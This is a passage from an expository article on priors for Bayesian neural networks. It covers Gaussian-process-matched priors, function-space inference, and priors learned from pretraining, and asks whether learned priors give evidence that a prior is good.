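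The method assumes that a Gaussian process describes the right kind of function, a choice that Tran and colleagues acknowledge is "essentially heuristic". The matched Gaussian prior still treats the weights as independent with mean zero, so the black-pixel argument still applies. Matching changes the likely size of the random weight on a black pixel, but the data still cannot correct that weight.

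Function-space inference removes the weight prior from the calculation. In a version that Tran and colleagues attribute to Sun and colleagues (2019), an approximate posterior must fit the training labels while keeping its distribution over functions close to a Gaussian process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This lets the user specify smoothness or scale directly. The divergence is hard to estimate, however, and Tran and colleagues warn that the gradient estimates can be inaccurate in high dimensions.

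Both approaches can enforce the chosen properties only at the inputs selected for the comparison. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used 32 training images at a time. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the properties do not automatically extend to unfamiliar inputs, and that including such inputs in the comparison is close to training on unfamiliar data. The gains on corrupted CIFAR-10 suggest that the benefits can extend somewhat beyond the selected inputs, but the method does not guarantee this.

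Wilson and Izmailov had also warned that forcing a network to match a simple Gaussian process can remove the useful biases that made the network attractive. If the match were perfect, the result would be equivalent to the Gaussian process. A kernel based on the distance between pixel values treats two photographs of the same cat in different positions as quite different, whereas convolutional layers build in some of the structure the photographs share. Tran and colleagues mostly avoid this loss because they keep the convolutional architecture and adjust only the variances, so the network cannot match its target very closely.

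### Priors learned from other tasks

A third approach takes the prior from data. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) start with a network already trained on ImageNet, with or without labels. They train it for a few more passes and record the weights along the way. The average of the recorded weights becomes the mean of a Gaussian, and their variation gives its covariance, including the main correlations between weights. This Gaussian approximates the ImageNet posterior around one solution and serves as the prior for a new task. The new output layer has no counterpart in the old task, so it gets an ordinary zero-mean Gaussian prior.

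This prior would be too confident if used directly, because being certain about the best weights for ImageNet doesn't justify the same certainty about the best weights for another task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore multiply the prior's covariance by a factor λ of at least 1, chosen using held-out data from the new task. On CIFAR-10, too small a λ did much more harm than too large a one.

They also tested whether the covariance is informative. They moved the same distance from the pretrained weights, either along the five directions in which the learned prior is widest or in random directions. The test loss on CIFAR-10 rose far less along the prior's widest directions. On CIFAR-100, the learned covariance consistently beat a prior with the same mean and equal variance in all directions, across different amounts of training data. Averaging over the posterior improved results further.

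Schnaus and colleagues build their learned prior with a Laplace approximation to the posterior of the earlier task. The main obstacle is storage, because a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, so its full covariance matrix has 10¹² entries. They represent the inverse of that matrix by two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one for each side of the layer, with 2 million entries in all. Combining the old task with the new one produces a sum that no longer has this form, so they compute the closest approximation that does.

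They choose separate scales for the prior, the likelihood and the temperature in each layer by minimizing an approximate PAC-Bayes bound, instead of tuning a single factor on held-out data. They report a smaller cold posterior effect and considerably better learning from a few labelled examples per class. Part of this may come from the tuned temperature rather than the prior.

Pretraining could also constrain some of the directions that a small dataset leaves unconstrained. The corners of ImageNet photographs are rarely all black, so the pretrained weights for those pixels have already been trained on varied values. None of these experiments isolates that effect.

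### Does a learned prior answer the demand for evidence?

Gelada and Buckman asked BNN users for evidence that their priors are any good. A prior learned from the labels of the new task would not count, because it would use those labels twice. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues avoid this by learning the prior from different labelled data, and they argue that any informative prior rests on earlier data in some form. In Gelada and Buckman's terms, the earlier tasks are a sample from the true distribution of tasks, and a uniform or standard Gaussian prior does not use that sample.

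The standard prior does not disappear, however. If the old data D₀ and the new data D₁ came from the same distribution, using the old posterior as the new prior would give

p(w | D₀, D₁) ∝ p(D₁ | w) p(D₀ | w) p(w)

where p(w) is the original Gaussian. A learned prior therefore amounts to the standard prior with more data. Where D₀ determines the weights well, p(w) hardly matters. Where neither dataset constrains them, the exact posterior still equals p(w), and a bright pixel that was black in both datasets would cause the same trouble as before. In practice, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' approximation may hide the problem, because it is built around a solution found by gradient descent, whose weights in such directions are usually small.

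For the same reason, the success of a pretrained prior is not evidence for the standard one. The pretrained prior is centred on a solution found by gradient descent, so it includes any preference that training adds.

Learning the prior means asking whether the old task resembles the new one, rather than whether Gaussian weights suit image classification. The first question is easier to test, as the choice of λ and the measurements of test loss show. But held-out images from the new task have the same black corners as its training images, so good results on them are no evidence about images with bright corners.
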